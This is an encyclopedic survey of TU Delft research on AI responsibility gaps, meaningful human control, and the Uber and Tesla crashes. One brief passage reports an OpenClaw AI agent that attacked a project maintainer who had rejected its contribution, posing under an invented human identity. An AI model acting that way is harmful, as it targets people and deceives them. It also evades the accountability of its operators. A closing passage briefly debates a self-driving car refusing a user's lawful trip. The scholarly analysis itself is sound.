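# TU Delft research on responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence

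## The problem before 2021: learning machines, blame and human control

A responsibility gap is a situation that calls for some form of responsibility that no human properly bears or exercises. The usual examples involve artificial intelligence, such as a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian when the person behind the wheel, the manufacturer and the agency that licensed the car each have a good excuse. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since 2004 about whether such gaps are real, what causes them and what anyone could do about them.

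Much of that argument has come from researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is at least four connected gaps, and proposed a way to design against all of them. At the time, Santoni de Sio worked in Delft's section for the ethics and philosophy of technology, and Mecacci worked in the department of cognitive artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Santoni de Sio left Delft in 2024, after twelve years, and is now a full professor at Eindhoven University of Technology.

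Their paper drew on two older bodies of work, one on why machines that learn make it hard to assign blame and the other on what it would take for people to stay in control of them.

### Matthias's dilemma

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument starts from the principle that it is just to hold a person responsible only if she had control over her behaviour and its consequences. Holding her responsible means either expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or directing attitudes such as resentment or praise at her. Matthias takes control to mean that she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of them.

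Ordinary machines fit this principle well. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and the operator who switches it on takes over control and responsibility. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, no one blames the technician. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

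Matthias argued that learning takes control of a machine away from both its maker and its operator, in stages. A programmer writes the statements in a conventional program and can read them back. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designer can only feed it test patterns and watch the output. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error while it is already at work, so errors are part of the method, and earlier tests go out of date as its weights change. Genetic programming, which evolves software by variation and selection, puts a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product. A machine that moves on its own may also fail where its maker cannot see it. At each stage, the programmer has less control over the machine's behaviour and its surroundings have more influence on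 it.

One of Matthias's cases is a lift in an office tower. It learns the building's traffic patterns, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented the wait. Adding a human supervisor would not help in the situations Matthias had in mind. A program for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas, for example, is needed only because no senior pathologist is available there. And no person could follow sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time.

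So society must either give up such machines or accept that no one can justly be blamed for some of what they do. Matthias thought giving them up was unrealistic, because simple, verifiable programs cannot manage traffic control, planetary exploration or automated diagnosis. He concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap, but left open how.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the inference that people lack control over a machine because they cannot predict its behaviour. He concedes in a footnote that the maker of the lift might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. In another footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge, such as the knowledge that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum, because it does not rule out errors. But a person who knows that a machine will sometimes err, without knowing when, may be to blame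 for putting it to work. Whether she is depends largely on how precisely she must be able to foresee the error.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. In his view, neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by such a weapon. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible, he concluded that deploying these weapons would be unethical. Sparrow considered giving up the machines an obligation, whereas Matthias considered it unrealistic.

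### Many hands

Responsibility gaps can arise without learning machines. Large organisations have long produced them, because so many people contribute to an outcome, in so many different ways, that it becomes hard even in principle to identify the person responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Dennis Thompson (2017) uses the case of an oil spill. Suppose a drilling team neglects a safety procedure. Managers had pressed the team to finish quickly, an executive had tolerated the incentives behind that pressure, and regulators had allowed deep drilling without insisting on more investment in safety. Everyone did something wrong, but nothing anyone did was nearly as bad as the spill. Thompson argues that even after each person has received a fair share of blame, the total falls short of the damage. People in organisations can also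 excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same thing if they hadn't. That is often true, but if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly, as a situation in which a collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its individual members can. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this definition in its review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*.

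Thompson still holds an executive responsible if she should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if she did not foresee a particular subordinate's specific act. By this standard, the maker of Matthias's lift would bear some responsibility. Thompson proposes appointing people to monitor an organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. His essay appeared in a volume co-edited by Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft. A year later, van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio published their own proposal for designing responsibility into organisations that include machines.

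### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their central phrase, "meaningful human control", from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, had proposed the principle that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support. Denmark, for example, declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. But according to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), nobody had provided a theory of meaningful human control detailed enough to guide engineers in designing systems or legislators in writing rules.

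Having a person "in the loop" is not enough for human control, since someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little. Contributing to the outcome on purpose is not enough either if the person cannot judge what the machine can do. A government also cannot solve the problem by deciding in advance whom to blame. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a conviction without them would be both unfair and hard to obtain.

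For a better standard Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven went to a theory about people. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in a book of 1998, had asked when a person is morally responsible for an everyday action, and answered that she needs "guidance control" over it. This has two parts:

- The mechanism that leads to the decision must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise the reason and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees a person in the street needing help, and knows that he ought to go out, but cannot, lacks this.
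- The mechanism must be the agent's own. She has to have taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may react to her morally because of them, and having appropriate evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashing and manipulation undermine ownership of this sort.

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. This matters for machines because, if responsibility depended on a uniquely human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a device would by itself end responsibility.

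Matthias had taken his own notion of control from the same book. Fischer and Ravizza mainly thought of the mechanism as processes inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to a whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. On this view, a person may have control without predicting everything the machine does. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result, even though she could not predict it, because she chose to rely on it.

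### Tracking and tracing

Each part of guidance control becomes a condition that a system has to satisfy. Both conditions are necessary.

*Tracking* replaces responsiveness to reasons. The system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief amounts to knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. For example, if a weapon's sensors check a target for children, they must register children when there are any and register none when there are not. The weapon's behaviour must then change in the way that the relevant people's moral reasons require.

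A machine can meet this requirement without any moral understanding of its own. A system that works with probabilities can qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose, but someone has to decide how reliable that is. Designers can also make the requirement easier to meet by simplifying the machine's surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still qualify if it has a lane to itself.

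The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose, so they might be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest tracking the traffic rules set by public authorities and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not one driver's own interpretation of either.

*Tracing* replaces ownership. An everyday example is the drunk driver, who is in no condition to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. For every action of a machine, tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the machine can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral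 reactions toward her because of those effects and her role in them.

One person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. This creates a responsibility gap, because no one both understands the weapon and is willing to answer for its use. Tracing therefore requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame afterwards.

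A system can meet either condition, tracking or tracing, without meeting the other. Suppose an algorithm learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and classifies new pictures without a mistake. But it has learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf. Suppose also that the engineer in charge is able to discover this, and knows that people will rightly hold her responsible when the classifier goes wrong. The system then satisfies tracing but not tracking, because she wants the output to depend on the animal and it depends on the background. A classifier that did pick out wolves, but which nobody understood or would answer for, would satisfy tracking but not tracing.

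A system can meet both conditions without being good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. That seems right about the commander. But elsewhere in the same paper they agree with critics that existing robots fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. The same weapon can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the "relevant" reasons are the commander's or the law's, and the account leaves that to be settled case by case.

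The research then turned to cars. The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) funded a project called Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving System, which produced the 2021 paper on the four gaps.

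## The 2021 paper: four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought the debate about AI had paid too little attention to the differences. In their view, Matthias had dealt only with blame and put too much weight on learning. They listed four forms of responsibility, using work by the legal philosopher John Gardner, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens and van de Poel, and asked how AI might weaken each.

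| Form of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | An avoidable crash of an automated car that nobody could individually predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | The duty of persons, in some circumstances, to explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient |
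| Public accountability | The duty of public agents to explain and justify their conduct to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | The forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals and values | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI |

### Culpability

After a serious harm, victims and the public want to know whether someone did wrong without a justification or an excuse. AI can give people new excuses. In the paper's example, one company makes a car, a second supplies its digital systems and a third develops the machine learning in them. The car also uses data from other people's driving. One agency sets technical standards, another regulates traffic and another licenses drivers. The system may change its behaviour as new data come in, and even its designers may not be able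 to follow its reasoning. If the car crashes, the people involved may have been able to avoid it together, and some may have acted wrongly. But none could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the crash alone, so each has a legitimate excuse.

Gaps of this kind arose long before AI, when many people contributed to the same outcome. AI adds opacity, which makes it harder for any individual to have the intention, foresight and control that blame requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect several bad effects. People who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People angry about a wrong also have no proper target for their anger, which may leave them feeling helpless or looking for a scapegoat. The paper offers no data for its prediction about incentives.

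### Moral accountability

People ask each other for reasons all the time, such as why someone was late or turned down a job, often with no thought of blame. Gardner called the capacity to answer such questions "basic responsibility". People try to avoid blame, but they generally want to be able to answer for themselves, because it lets them see their actions as connected to their own reasons. Someone who expects questions also tends to think beforehand about how her actions will affect others.

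The doctor in the paper's example uses a deep learning system that was trained on well-established cases and now classifies new ones. She cannot tell how it separates a positive diagnosis from a negative one, and to a large extent neither can its designers. When a patient asks for the reasons behind a diagnosis, she can say little. This gap exists even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody has done anything wrong.

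Secrecy can have the same effect even when the developers fully understand their system. Companies withhold data and engineering details to prevent industrial espionage and to keep customers dependent on them. Engineers may also find it hard to discuss with one another the purpose of the technology they are building.

### Public accountability

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci took their definition of accountability for people in public office from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It usually has three stages. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and often to explain and justify it. The forum can then ask questions and, after that, pass judgement.

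The actor must also face possible consequences. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but still obtain redress for people. An official who faces no possible consequences is only handing out information. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because an agency can publish everything it has without any particular body examining it.

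AI disturbs this relationship by changing who makes the decisions. Welfare offices and similar agencies used to rely on case managers who met citizens and had considerable discretion. Stavros Zouridis and colleagues, whose research the 2021 paper draws on, describe how digital systems moved much of that discretion to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. The public rarely sees what these people do, and many of them work for private contractors, who do not answer to voters. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes contractors for American states who could not or would not explain why their systems had made mistakes about welfare benefits. Agencies also exchange more data than they used to, so a citizen harmed by a wrong entry may not know which agency to approach.

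Guido Noto La Diega (2018), in *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, distinguished technical, organisational and legal "black boxes". A technical black box is an algorithm whose workings people cannot follow. Dividing work among agencies and contractors can hide a decision just as well, as can legal protections such as trade secrets. A forum that fully understood the algorithm might still not find out who chose the data or approved the rules.

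Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already applied Bovens's definition to weapons. They placed accountability gaps at three levels:

- *Technical:* the design of the weapon makes it impossible to retrieve information about its decisions, so its operators cannot explain them.
- *Socio-technical:* the information exists, but the operators lack the skill or the motivation to interpret it.
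- *Governance:* the operators could give an account, but no institution presses them, their commanders or the engineers to do so.

They also found no process for an institution to supervise such a weapon while it is in use. Verdiesen (2024) kept the three levels in her Delft doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Active responsibility

Blame and both kinds of accountability concern what someone has already done, while active responsibility concerns what people should do beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believed that nobody had yet described a gap in active responsibility as such. They relied on Udo Pesch's observation that engineers work between science, the market and the state, and often lack a clear idea of their own role, such as whether they should aim at truth, innovation or market share.

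The paper divides this gap in two, following van de Poel and Martin Sand. A gap in "obligation" means that people don't see their duty. The example is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, but doesn't think it is her job to limit the damage they may do to people's well-being, privacy or political freedom. A gap in "virtue" means that people know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Soldiers with a new AI-based weapon may know that they must obey international law and still break it, because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Persuading the manager that the duty is hers might change her conduct, but reminding the soldiers of the law would not help much.

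These cases differ from the car crash. The manager has a duty whether or not she recognises it, and she may well be to blame for ignoring it. So there can be a gap in active responsibility without a gap in culpability.

The gaps tend to worsen one another. A manager who sees no duty to look for harms will not learn about them, and her staff can later say that they did not know. If they escape blame, they have less reason to look for harms next time. A doctor who cannot explain a system's output will have trouble noticing its mistakes, while regular questions from patients would push her to learn its limits. Five years after the 2021 paper, active responsibility was still getting less attention than blame. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the debate on AI concentrates on to whom an action can be attributed and who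 is liable for it, then to some extent on the obligation to justify it, and only after that on duties of care.

### Fatalism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci then used the four gaps to criticise earlier answers. They called one view, which they attributed to Matthias and Sparrow, "fatalism": the gap is new and nobody can close it. They replied that the culpability gap is not entirely new, and that a better conception of human control might close much of it. The second claim depends on whether their own remedy works.

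Views close to fatalism have since returned in a different form. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable. They built a list of 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

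Their conclusion is narrower than Matthias's, because they think accountability is impossible only under the current arrangement. A rule that every agent must have an identifiable operator would change the OpenClaw case. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and proves that accountability is impossible under formally specified conditions. The proof leaves open whether people can build systems that don't meet those conditions.

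### Deflationism and tolerable failure

"Deflationists" hold that the gap is neither new nor a problem. The simplest version of this view is that if AI reduces deaths on the road or in hospitals, a few deaths for which nobody is to blame are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this ignores individual rights and who bears the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a more careful argument that considers both in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015).

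They argue against Sparrow, starting with the example of child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but that does not excuse the adults who armed the child. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is responsible for what follows. In the same way, they argue, senior officers and politicians would be responsible for unjust killings by nearly autonomous robots.

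However, Simpson and Müller think that in all engineering, some failures are nobody's fault. A bridge has to meet a certain standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If the engineer puts too much sand in the concrete, a collapse is her fault. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, it is the driver's fault. But if the bridge collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted resources that people needed elsewhere.

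For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets its standard. Suppose the standard for a malaria drug is that it causes hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. Someone has to count the cases among all its users to find out whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, the company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it is not blameworthy for selling the drug.

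A robot weapon differs from a bridge because the people at risk have not agreed to it and seem to get nothing from it. Country B protects its own soldiers and exposes country A's civilians to a machine. Simpson and Müller accept that it would be wrong to save some people by endangering others. They illustrate this with a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected:

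- If a policy reduces everyone's risk to 1 in a million, 20 deaths are expected.
- If it reduces the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises that of the other million to 1 in 100,000, only 11 deaths are expected. It is still objectionable, because a million people face five times their earlier risk for the sake of the rest.
- If it removes the risk for 10 million people and reduces it to 1 in a million for the others, 10 deaths are expected and everyone is safer than before.

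They compare robot weapons to the last of these policies. The robots are acceptable on this score only if the civilians' risk of unjust death is lower with an army that includes robots than with an all-human army, and is also as low as is technologically feasible. If both conditions hold, the civilians are safer than they would be with an all-human army, even though B's soldiers gain more. Malfunctions will still kill some civilians, and no one will be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," and want governments to test and license the weapons.

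Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that society should not pursue culpability at all costs, and that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and morally acceptable. They object that Simpson and Müller take a reasonable standard of care for granted when that is the point in dispute. Engineers and courts have such standards for bridges, but lawyers disagree about whether anyone can set them for AI in the same way. The American legal scholar Ryan Calo has pointed out that the usual legal assumptions about foresight may not fit systems with emergent behaviour. Designers may also be unable to tell that a system treats some people unfairly, in which case they cannot show that it meets a standard of fairness.

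This objection has force. Simpson and Müller themselves call it a deep and difficult question whether *r*₂ would be higher or lower than *r*₁, and it is harder still for a system that keeps learning. But the objection does not refute their principle. If someone could measure the risks and set a defensible standard, the remaining gap would be the kind that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept.

They also complain that the phrase "as low as technologically feasible" encourages engineers to set the standard themselves. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying exclusively on the opinion of other doctors. This criticism is weaker, because Simpson and Müller say that the tolerance level depends on moral as well as technical considerations, and they make public authorities responsible for setting it.

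### Explainable AI

"Solutionism" is the belief that a new tool can by itself solve a social or political problem. In technical solutionism, that tool is explainable AI, meaning systems whose users can study and understand how inputs lead to outputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value such systems as part of a strategy, but argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps.

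Explaining an AI system's decisions is not sufficient, because responsibility is spread over many people as well as many lines of code. An explanation may also come too late. A few specialists might reconstruct a decision some time after the event even though nobody could have foreseen or prevented it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations may even do damage, because a system that gives reasons for its decisions can look like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from the people behind it. Explanations may also make people subject to the decisions appear to have more control than they do, and designers could exploit this to escape responsibility.

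Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the example of a military commander to show that explainability is not always necessary. A commander with enough knowledge and training to understand that a system is unpredictable can be culpable for deploying it if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same applies to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, or the head of a road safety agency who allows it there, knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. This concession removes much of Matthias's gap. They add that the reasoning is more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions.

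Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident that responsibility is possible without explanations. In their example, a company's hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that it would discriminate. If only someone at the firm that developed it were responsible, the many companies using it would have little reason to check its results. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person, such as the personnel manager Herbert, to make each decision. When Herbert disagrees with the system's ranking, he needs to know the reasons for it. Without them, he cannot tell whether the ranking is a mistake or is based on information he lacks.

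Knowing that a system is unreliable may be enough to make someone like the commander culpable for deploying it, but it would not help Herbert tell April why she was rejected. The doctor is in the same position with her patient. Some kind of explanation therefore looks much closer to necessary for moral accountability than the example of the commander suggests.

### Liability reform

Lawyers have proposed other ways to deal with accidents where they cannot prove that anyone was at fault. One is a compensation scheme that pays victims regardless of who was to blame. Another is "electronic personhood", a legal status for some AI systems, which the European Parliament considered in 2017. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see a risk of "legal solutionism" in both, because they determine who pays, but not who was responsible or how to prevent the next accident.

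Liability has limits. It normally requires provable harm, so a reckless engineer whose product happens to hurt nobody faces no claim. It also works poorly when harm results from many small faults. Van de Poel and colleagues give the example of pollution, where it would probably make no sense to hold each person liable for a tiny share, though others may still blame or shame them for it. A rich company can also pay damages without changing its behaviour. The researchers therefore want changes in liability to be combined with stronger moral and public accountability and a professional culture that takes active responsibility seriously.

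No-fault liability is still useful. One concern in the paper was that a culpability gap would deprive victims of compensation, which a no-fault scheme can provide. Such rules may also change behaviour. Simpson and Müller, who think that morality permits some malfunctions, suggest that holding someone legally liable for every malfunction might greatly reduce unjust deaths in war.

Legal personhood is harder to defend as an answer to the four gaps, though it remains under discussion. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) treats the responsibility gap as a strain on tort law that arises when highly autonomous objects cause harm but cannot be liable for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility of a large amount of activity by AI systems with no responsible entity behind it. An AI system with legal personhood and assets could pay damages, but as Nguyen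 and colleagues point out, it cannot feel remorse, and its legal status would not train a soldier or make a manager aware of her duties.

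## Meaningful human control as the remedy, from proposal to tests

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci proposed to address all four gaps together through the two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant people's reasons. Tracing requires that someone understand the system and be able to answer for it.

For tracking, designers first list everyone involved in designing, regulating, controlling and using the system, and work out how far its behaviour reflects, or should reflect, each person's reasons. This widens the search for people who may be culpable or accountable, because it includes companies and regulators who never operate the system. It also supports active responsibility, since managers, engineers and officials can see in advance where values conflict and which part of the problem they are responsible for. Some of the response to people's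 reasons can come from people elsewhere in the sociotechnical system rather than from the machine.

For tracing, designers look at what people know, what they can do and what motivates them. This bears on every gap:

- *Culpability:* managers may know how to prevent an accident but not care enough, while drivers care but lack the skill, so that nobody can fairly be blamed. Tracing is meant to prevent this, and also to prevent scapegoating, where a driver takes the blame for something she had no fair chance to avoid.
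- *Moral accountability:* a doctor must be able and willing to understand her diagnostic system well enough to explain her decision to a patient.
- *Public accountability:* civil servants, and not only their contractors, must be able to explain what their agency does.
- *Active responsibility:* people need the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to carry out their duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to build a "culture of responsibility" around AI, as aviation built a culture of safety.

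They called this a sketch and left the question of how far it can close the gaps to later philosophical, empirical and technical work. Some of the conditions match their gaps almost by definition. If tracing requires that the doctor can explain her diagnosis, then a system that satisfies tracing leaves no gap in her moral accountability. But the requirement does not show how to give her that ability when even the designers cannot follow the system. It is also stricter than the 2018 definition, which needed only one suitable person somewhere in the design or use of the system. That person could be a programmer, whose understanding does not help the doctor answer her patient.

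### The Uber crash

The paper's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates such accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could no longer cope. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer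 0.02 seconds before it.

On a narrow view of control, Vasquez was in control because the car would have responded if she had braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci found this too simple. To develop features faster, Uber had intended to test them on public roads before they were safe. Arizona's authorities had made the tests possible because they wanted to attract technology companies. The car's behaviour depended on both plans, so Uber and the authorities also seem to bear some moral culpability. They therefore owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

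The NTSB identified much the same people without using the Delft theory. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The others were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, was crossing outside a crosswalk.

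The map of reasons shows who influenced the car, but blame also depends on what those people knew and neglected, so assigning it requires the investigators' findings too. Arizona's failure to check what technology companies were doing counts against the state, but wanting them to come was not wrong in itself.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote as if the courts had already found Vasquez liable for the death, but her criminal case was still open in 2021. Prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages and that the show was playing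 on a second phone. They also blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee. Prosecutors had declined to charge the company.

The only person convicted was the one at the wheel. She was partly to blame, since the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Uber was not prosecuted, but that does not prove there was a responsibility gap. If its managers deserved blame and did not get it, the failure was in not holding them responsible.

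### A scale of reasons

The method behind the map came from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019, in print 2020). They started with the traffic psychologist John Michon's model of driving, which distinguishes planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. On this model, someone who only chooses the destination still has a kind of control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this demanded too little, because the car might carry out her plan in ways she can neither understand nor influence. The model also does not distinguish human from artificial controllers, although only humans can bear responsibility.

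They extended the model with ideas from the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman had distinguished intentions for the present moment from plans for later, and Joseph Raz had argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action. Their "proximity scale" orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. The intention to brake is at the near end, the plan to get home is further away, and society's laws and norms are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and take effect through nearer ones. Only the order matters, so a steering command is still a near reason even if a vehicle on Mars responds to it 14 minutes late.

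Each kind of reason has typical holders, with drivers towards the near end of the scale and governments towards the far end. The scale therefore covers Uber's development plans and Arizona's economic policy as well as Vasquez's failure to brake.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, killing the driver. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited abilities and that the driver had not supervised it. The car did respond to his near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it could not act on his intention to arrive safely, because it did not recognise the lorry and could not detect that he was unready to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car whose driver ignores repeated warnings should slow down and stop in the emergency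 lane. Tracking leads here to a specific design requirement that would not have followed from a rule that the driver must stay alert.

### Which reasons should count

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio counted intentions, plans, values and norms all as reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022), also then at Delft, argued that this conflates motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires on which someone acts, with normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. A machine that tracks people's intentions will also track those based on mistakes.

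Veluwenkamp argued that meaningful human control has to concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict acts on her motivating reasons all the time, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. If acting on motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be fully in control. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop.

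This seems right, and it changes what the Uber case shows. The test car responded well to the company's motives, which was part of the trouble, but not to the fact that a person was crossing the road. Identifying whose plans shaped a machine can therefore help explain an accident without showing that anyone had meaningful control.

Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared. If braking would save a life, that is as much a reason for the designer as for the operator. A car might then track every relevant reason, and nobody could tell from this whose reasons they were or who should answer for the result. He saw three ways out:

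- Defenders of the account could reject moral theories on which all reasons are shared, but many philosophers hold such theories.
- They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility they started from.
- They could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the system responds to good reasons. Veluwenkamp preferred this.

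His solution would change which conditions match which gaps, because tracking would no longer extend blame to companies and regulators. Uber's managers would be responsible because of what they understood, or were in a position to understand, about the car and their own role. This change would lose little, because matching conditions to gaps never established whether the managers were culpable.

Even the right reasons may not settle what a system should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, another paper from Delft, uses Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't equally good either, because then it would be reasonable to choose by tossing a coin. Kozlovski thinks such choices are common. For example, an officer facing soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages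 has good reasons both to negotiate and to punish them. Software could calculate an answer by weighting every consideration, but someone would have to invent the weights.

Kozlovski also doubts that machines should always track normative reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse.

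As Kozlovski reports it, the rule for the proximity scale is that a car should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. For example, if Lucy takes the wheel because she feels like driving, the car lets her. If she then fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again, because safety is the more distant reason. Kozlovski objects that the scale needs a common unit for comparing reasons, and that such a unit may not exist.

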